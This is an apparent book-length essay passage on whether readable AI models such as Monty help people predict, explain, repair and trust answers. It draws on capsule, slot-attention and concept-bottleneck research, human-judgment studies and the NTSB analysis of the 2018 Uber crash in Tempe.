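In April 2026, the Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* reported improved compositional modelling and a research prototype of a two-dimensional sensor module. But the August revision of *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* still says that the theory's implications for learning compositional objects have not been tested in computational models. The project has working prototypes of composition, but the full scheme, with its top-down expectations, remains a theory. A real system's steps from a logo to a mug may therefore be easier or harder to follow than those in the invented example.

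### When learned parts don't keep to their roles

Monty's plan for learned components assumes that each part will keep doing its assigned job. Researchers have tried for years to build neural networks whose parts have fixed jobs, but the parts often end up doing something else.

Capsule networks are the best-known attempt to make a network build wholes out of parts. A capsule is a group of units that is supposed to represent one part and its pose. A routing procedure sends each capsule's output to the larger whole it fits best, so the active capsules should form a tree that a person could read, with a mug's handle and body under the mug. In 2023, Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues argued that the original capsule network doesn't learn such trees, and that many of its capsules get too little training signal to learn anything.

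Kalleli, Efros and Aubry (2026), in *Bottom-up modeling of repeated elements via single image analysis-by-synthesis*, say that capsule networks and related methods struggle beyond simple synthetic images, except in much easier settings such as one object per picture. Their own network handles real photographs of repeated objects, such as mugs on a shelf. It learns one small picture of a mug, called a prototype, and describes each mug on the shelf by its position, rotation, scale, colour change and probability of being present, plus one number for any other difference in appearance. The network redraws the photograph from this description, and training reduces the difference between the drawing and the original. The researchers tested it on 116 photographs.

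This description is about as readable as Monty's hypotheses, but the names can be wrong. Kalleli and colleagues warn that if all the parts train together from the start, the part that draws the mug can also learn to move, resize and colour it, or even to paint the background. Rotation shows how the same thing could happen to an entry with a clear name:

visible tilt = rotation entry + tilt in the drawn mug

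The finished picture depends only on the sum of the rotation entry and any lean already in the drawing. A mug that leans by 20 degrees could have a rotation entry of 20 and an upright drawing, or an entry of 0 and a drawing that already leans by 20 degrees. Both reproduce the photograph equally well, so training does not favor the version in which the rotation entry matches the mug's actual rotation.

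The remedy is to train in stages. For the first 100 rounds, the network learns only the background. In the next 500 it learns everything except the extra appearance number, which stays at zero so that every mug has to share the same drawing. It can use that number only in the last 2,500 rounds. Limiting appearance to a single number also leaves little room to encode other information. The researchers also train on randomly cropped and rotated pieces of the photograph, because otherwise the network may just reproduce it with coloured blobs. Like the remedies for leaks in concept bottlenecks, these precautions work by restricting what the network can do.

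### Slots and readable heads

Slot attention is a method that gives a network a few separate lists of numbers, called slots, and makes them compete for parts of the image. In simplified form, the share of patch i that goes to slot j is:

aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ·qⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(kᵢ·qₗ / √d)

Here kᵢ is a list of numbers computed from the patch, qⱼ is a list computed from the slot, and d is the length of a slot. The shares of each patch add up to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The model then updates each slot using its share of the patches, and repeats the process. Ideally, one slot ends up representing the mug and another the bowl.

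The slots start from random numbers, so the mug may be in slot 3 on one run and slot 5 on the next. The numbers in a slot also have no names. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025) train classifiers on labelled objects to read named properties, such as shape, colour and size, from each slot. A symbolic program then classifies the whole scene by comparing these properties with those of earlier examples, letting more specific examples overrule general ones. The system was competitive with other models on CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes.

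These classifiers resemble probes, except that the symbolic program receives only their outputs. If the program classifies a scene by its small metal cube, the classification really is based on the cube. This is true only of the steps from the classifiers onwards. If a slot has combined a mug with its shadow and the classifier labels the result a pitcher, the program will apply its rules correctly to the wrong label.

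De Olim Gaul and colleagues also train the network separately from the program, which helps keep the property names accurate. As they point out, it also means nobody knows in advance whether those properties are useful for the final task. They partly compensate by combining properties into larger ones, such as "small metal cube", and selecting the combinations that help.

A network can have a separate place for each property without handling the properties separately. *Successes and Limitations of Object-Centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* notes that models designed to separate such properties perform very poorly on new combinations. A network trained on red mugs and blue bowls could have one entry for colour and one for shape and still fail on a blue mug. Slot-based and similar models look more promising, but most tests have used new combinations of objects rather than of properties.

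An older design puts the readable part at the end of an ordinary network. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced the last layers of several image classifiers with an explicit model of how an object's parts are arranged. The model has several arrangements for each category, which correspond roughly to viewpoints, and it also estimates which areas something else is covering. The new networks recognised partly hidden objects much better than the originals did. The researchers argue that people can also understand a prediction from the parts the network found, the viewpoint and the covered areas.

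The parts are clusters of activity in the layers below. The researchers identified some of them, such as the top of a bicycle wheel, by looking at the image patches that activated them most, which is also how people name items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A further finding was that networks built on one common family of classifiers could cope with hidden objects in two ways, by locating whatever was in front or by becoming insensitive to it. In the second case, a map of the covered areas would explain little of the network's success, because the early layers would already have reduced the effect of whatever was in front.

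Kortylewski and colleagues also review earlier models that built objects from parts. Many needed people to supply much of the structure, and some that learned it with less help ended up with parts nobody could explain. Monty does not face this trade-off for now because its designers specified the structure and its parts are just points on a surface.

### Does partial structure narrow the search?

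Supporters of explicit models can reply that a partly readable system is still easier to debug, because developers can check what passes between its components. Suppose a system has 16 components in a chain, and each passes a readable message to the next. If the final answer is wrong, a developer can check the message in the middle. If that message is correct, the fault comes later, and otherwise it comes earlier. Four checks are enough to find the faulty component, because each one halves the number of candidates. A vision transformer's layers also form a chain, but nobody can tell from looking at the 150,000 numbers that leave layer 6 whether they are wrong.

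This is a good argument, and it doesn't require every component to be readable. The developer could also replace a learned sensor module with the old formulas, rerun the attempt and see whether the error disappeared. That test would be much harder without a fixed message format.

The search works only if people can recognise a wrong message. They can check a location by measuring it, but they can't check a list of 64 texture numbers this way. The fault also has to be in one place. In the tilted mug example, the rotation entry and the drawing are both wrong, but the errors cancel out, so the final picture shows no sign of a problem. Loops can also make the search blame the wrong module. In the café example, the lower module sent a wrong message because of misleading input from the higher module, although both had followed their rules. A developer who stopped at that message would have wrongly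 blamed the lower module.

The structure helps less when more of the computation happens between one readable message and the next. A Monty with learned textures and geometric poses would keep most of its advantage, because developers could still inspect the shapes and the scoring. If its learning modules were neural networks, a developer might find the faulty module after a few checks, but would then have to interpret a deep network, though one whose inputs and outputs they understood.

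## What people can do with a readable model

A developer might read Monty's records to predict an error, explain one afterwards, fix its cause, or decide whether to trust an answer. Someone explaining an error knows the answer was wrong and may have months to study it, while someone deciding whether to trust an answer may have only seconds and doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

### Predicting an error

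*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula. Everyone saw the formula's price for each apartment, and some also saw the formula itself. The short version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. A long version used eight features instead of two and gave almost exactly the same prices.

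In two of the experiments, people had to guess the price the formula would predict before seeing it. Those who could see the short formula guessed best, while those who could see the long one did worse than people who saw no formula. If eight multipliers are too many to help, a list of thousands of hypotheses probably is too, unless software picks out the few that matter.

The researchers themselves got more out of the formula. They could see that it added a lot to the price for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms. They therefore tested people on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and on an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the price of the invented one. The researchers write that such cases would have been harder to find with a black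 box.

So people can predict errors by reading a model, at least when they know what it leaves out and why that matters. A developer who knows that Monty ignores missing surfaces, for example, could predict trouble with a cup that matches a stored mug except that it has no handle. But this prediction comes from knowing the scoring rule, not from looking at a plot of the mug. Plots alone are less reliable guides, as the handwritten 2 showed.

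### Explaining a crash

One night in March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a place with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated the crash and published its report in 2019. Uber's software did not store three-dimensional models as Monty does, but it kept an explicit record of each object it detected, with a location, a class and a predicted path. The possible classes were vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other", which meant an unknown object. From this record, the investigators could reconstruct how the software had handled the woman:

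| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Software's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | Began a new history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | Began a new history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between not moving and along the left lane | Began a new history at each switch |
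| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | Began a new history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The table shows that, until the last two seconds, the predicted path went back to "not moving" whenever the class changed. This happened because the software discarded an object's earlier locations when its class changed, and without them it could not work out that the woman was moving. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in that lane, to travel along it. A few of her earlier locations would have shown that she was walking across the lane the whole time.

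This explains well why the predicted paths were wrong, and it identified something engineers could fix. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier locations when its class changed, and to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. It then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the collision. However, that version differed in several ways, including how well it classified her, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the earlier locations would have helped on its own. Replaying the original classes with only that rule changed would have isolated its effect.

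The record doesn't explain why the learned classifier labeled the woman as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. The NTSB writes in one passage that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk, and in another that identifying objects is challenging for any such system, but neither statement explains the changing labels. The list of objects contains the classifier's outputs, and explaining those would take the kind of tools researchers use on deep networks.

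The record also did not prevent the crash. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Earlier logs may well have contained similar cases where the system lost an object's tracking history without causing harm, but a readable log helps only if someone reads it and knows what to look for.

Much of the explanation also came from sources other than the list of objects. Video from inside the car showed that the operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

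The case is old but still a fair test of what an explicit record can offer after an accident. If the software had gone straight from camera images to steering, it would have produced no list of classes and paths, and the investigators could not have found the discarded histories this way.

### Repairing one object

Suppose a developer finds a stray point in Monty's model of a mug, in the air beside the mug's wall. Because Monty stores a separate model of each object, the developer can delete the point without changing the model of a soup can.

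The edit can still affect what Monty answers when it senses a soup can, because the two objects compete. Let Sₘ be the score of the best hypothesis for object m after a fixed series of observations. Then

answer = argmaxₘ Sₘ

Deleting a point from the mug's model can change only the mug's score, so the other objects stay in the same order relative to each other. If the answer changes, it must change to or from the mug. For example, repairing the mug's model can't make Monty misidentify a can as a pitcher. A developer with old recordings would need to recheck only those in which the mug won or might now win.

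This argument applies only if there are no votes and the sensor follows the same path. In a live run, the edit might change a goal state and so send the sensor elsewhere. It might also change which hypotheses fall so far behind the leading hypothesis that Monty stops updating them.

A vision transformer has one part that works similarly. Its last layer has a separate set of 769 numbers for "coffee mug", and changing them doesn't affect the scores for other labels. But those numbers only weight the outputs of earlier layers, and none of them is labeled "handle". If the network misses mugs because an earlier layer doesn't distinguish handles from shadows, the developer has to change weights that every other category also uses.

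Named concepts make a network easier to correct, but the corrections can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers raised the value of every concept that the labels listed as present in a picture, then had the network classify the picture again. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. The change corrected 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled 2.7% of the right ones. On a collection of bird pictures, it corrected 61% of the wrong answers and spoiled 9.9% of the right ones. Most of the bird answers were right to begin with, so these percentages amount to roughly 830 answers corrected and 440 spoiled.

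Those 440 answers went wrong even though the researchers had used the labels to decide which values to raise. Each correction also applies to only one picture and needs someone who knows which concepts are present. Deleting Monty's stray point, by contrast, would be a lasting fix.

Leadholm and colleagues did not test repairs of this kind, so the case for them rests on Monty's design. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Monty learned 77 objects one after another and forgot far less than the transformer. Learning a new object and repairing an old one both depend on changing one model without altering the others. Monty's small loss of accuracy also fits the argument about competing scores, since a newly learned model of a fork can outscore the model of a spoon when the object is a spoon.

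To limit the transformer's forgetting, the researchers stopped each stage of its training at 90% accuracy on the current object. They couldn't use another method common in such tests, which is to let the network choose only among the objects in the current stage so that training doesn't lower its scores for earlier ones. Because each stage had only one object, the network's only available answer would always have been right, and it would have learned nothing.

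Leadholm and colleagues consider the objection that Monty avoids forgetting by adding storage for each new object. They reply that an earlier model with reference frames resisted forgetting even with fixed storage, and that Monty still ended up with far fewer parameters than the transformer.

The reply about fixed storage is better than comparing the totals, because the objection is about where new knowledge goes, not how much room it takes. A designer could add a small new part to a network for each object and freeze the old parts, and that network would also keep what it had learned. So the experiment is weak evidence that reference frames prevent forgetting. The objection hardly matters for repair, though, because a developer who wants to correct only the model of the mug benefits from separate storage, whatever the reason for it.

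Separate storage makes some repairs slower. If a faulty depth camera had distorted all 77 models, the developer would have to correct or relearn each one. If Monty stored a logo once for use on many mugs, the developer could fix it on all of them with one correction, but a careless edit would also spoil it on all of them.

### Deciding whether to trust an answer

The apartment experiments also tested whether people noticed when the formula was badly wrong. The researchers had foreseen from the formula that it would overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the price, staying closer to the inflated figure. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

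Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a formula, and seeing the formula afterwards did no harm. In the fourth, the harm returned, except when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. The problem therefore seems to depend on how and when people see a model's workings, which designers can change.

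Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies on explanations of image classifiers, with 50 people in each. They compared Grad-CAM's highlighted pictures, which are post-hoc, with three classifiers that are readable by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of an image. ProtoPNet is the network Rudin proposed, which matches parts of a bird with parts of training pictures. ProtoTree arranges similar matches in a decision tree. In one task, people saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. In another, they saw four answers with explanations and had to pick the right one, which would succeed 25% of the time by guessing. The results for birds were:

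| Method | Right answers that people believed | Wrong answers that people believed | Correct picks out of four, when the classifier was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers with every method. An explanation helps people decide whether to trust an answer only if they believe right answers more often than wrong ones. The difference was about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet and 18 for BagNet, but only 5 for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. In the task with four answers, however, Grad-CAM did best. Being readable by design evidently doesn't guarantee that a method will help people more.

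ProtoTree's poor results are the most relevant to Monty. People answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly. But when they had to find the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's reasoning, they judged its answers about as accurately as if they had guessed. Their own ratings of how similar two bird parts looked had almost no relation to ProtoTree's scores. They could follow the procedure but couldn't tell whether each comparison was sound. People reading Monty's models could have the same difficulty with a learned texture code, but less with a location that they can measure.

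*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the studies in *HIVE* sorted the matched parts by category and hid the classifiers' similarity scores, so people did not see the process that produced the answer. It adds that people give unreliable ratings when they have to put fine-grained numbers on vague ideas. *HIVE* had simplified the explanations because the full ones were too much for people in pilot studies. ProtoTree, for example, had 511 decision nodes, and the final study asked people to decide at only two. The explanations people could manage therefore left out part of the computation.

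Newer studies use concept bottlenecks, whose named concepts are easier to check than similarity scores. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 dermatology clinicians diagnosed skin conditions and 104 lay people played blackjack, each with a model's advice. The concepts brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not make those choices significantly more accurate. Changing the concept values often increased people's trust in the model, and this trust was sometimes misplaced.

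Only 7 of the 12 clinicians and 23 of the 52 players who could change a concept did so. The clinicians made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. The clinician study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy because it had only 12 clinicians judging ten images each.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran larger studies, with 705 people in all. In one, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help and 81% with the model's answer. When they also saw six named concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", they were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change the concepts. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant.

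The concepts seem to have helped more on the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer were right about 55% of these emails, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts. The model was wrong on two emails in ten, so this gain of 13 points would raise overall accuracy by only 2.6 points, which is easy to miss. The evidence is not strong, because the result only just passed the usual threshold for significance, but it is the opposite of the result in the apartment experiments. The difference may be that people could check each concept against the email, whereas in the apartment experiments they had no way to check whether a bathroom was worth $350,000.

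The other study asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart. From the two studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts improve on an opaque model's advice only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively work with the model. The last condition is the hardest to interpret, because people who choose to use the controls may be more careful anyway. Mistaken concepts may also lower people's trust in the model, which could help them if its answer is also wrong but hurt them if it is right.

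Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty without human participants, and there seems to be no controlled study of people reading its hypotheses. There is some reason to expect the hypotheses to help readers. Anyone who can see the mug can easily check "sensor near the top of the handle." The list of hypotheses also includes the runner-up, so readers don't see just one answer with a persuasive case for it. But the list is very long, and its evidence values are not probabilities.

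A trial could show one group only Monty's answers and another group the answers with the leading hypotheses, then ask both groups which answers were wrong. With noise and new orientations, Monty was wrong about 12% of the time, so a person who judged 50 ordinary attempts would see only about six errors. The researchers would need to include extra errors and report how well people judged those errors separately, since the email study suggests an overall average can hide the benefit. They could also test whether people do better if they examine the object themselves first.

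### What a readable record leaves open

A record can be clear and still be false. For example, 2.5 seconds before the crash in Tempe, Uber's system recorded a bicycle and predicted that it would travel along the left lane. Nothing in the entry showed that it was wrong. The investigators knew it was false because they knew where the car had hit the woman. Monty's hypotheses have the same limitation. A high evidence value means a hypothesis fits the sensor's messages and the stored models, and either of those can be wrong.

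The object may also be something the system has never learned. Uber's software had a class for such objects, "other", and applied it to the woman several times. But the software assumed that objects in this class were not moving, so recognising that it couldn't identify her didn't help. Other systems have no such class. The less accurate blackjack model of Furby and colleagues was trained on a deck with unusual aces and sevens, and then had to read ordinary ones. It had concepts for things like the total of the player's hand, but none for an unfamiliar card. Monty can report an unknown object, but only if no hypothesis has positive evidence. A new travel cup shaped much like the stored mug would probably gather enough evidence to be identified as the mug.

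A car can act unsafely even when an entry in its object model is correct. By 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's system had recorded the woman as fully in the car's path. It still misclassified her, but it had her location right, and that location meant the car should brake. The software didn't brake immediately because Uber had added a one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether.

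The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay raised the speed at impact. The car was going 43 mph when the delay began and hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked at once within the software's limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have lowered the speed at impact to about 23 mph. The record would have contained the same entry in all three cases.

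How sure a system needs to be before it acts depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose p is the probability that a person is in the way, C is the cost of hitting them and F is the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when the expected cost of driving on is higher:

pC > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + C)

If a collision is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above about 0.1%. The hypothesis that matters most for safety may therefore be far down the list, and someone who reads only the top few entries could miss it. Monty's list might well include that hypothesis, but its evidence value couldn't be used as a probability in this calculation until someone had measured how often hypotheses with that value turn out to be true.
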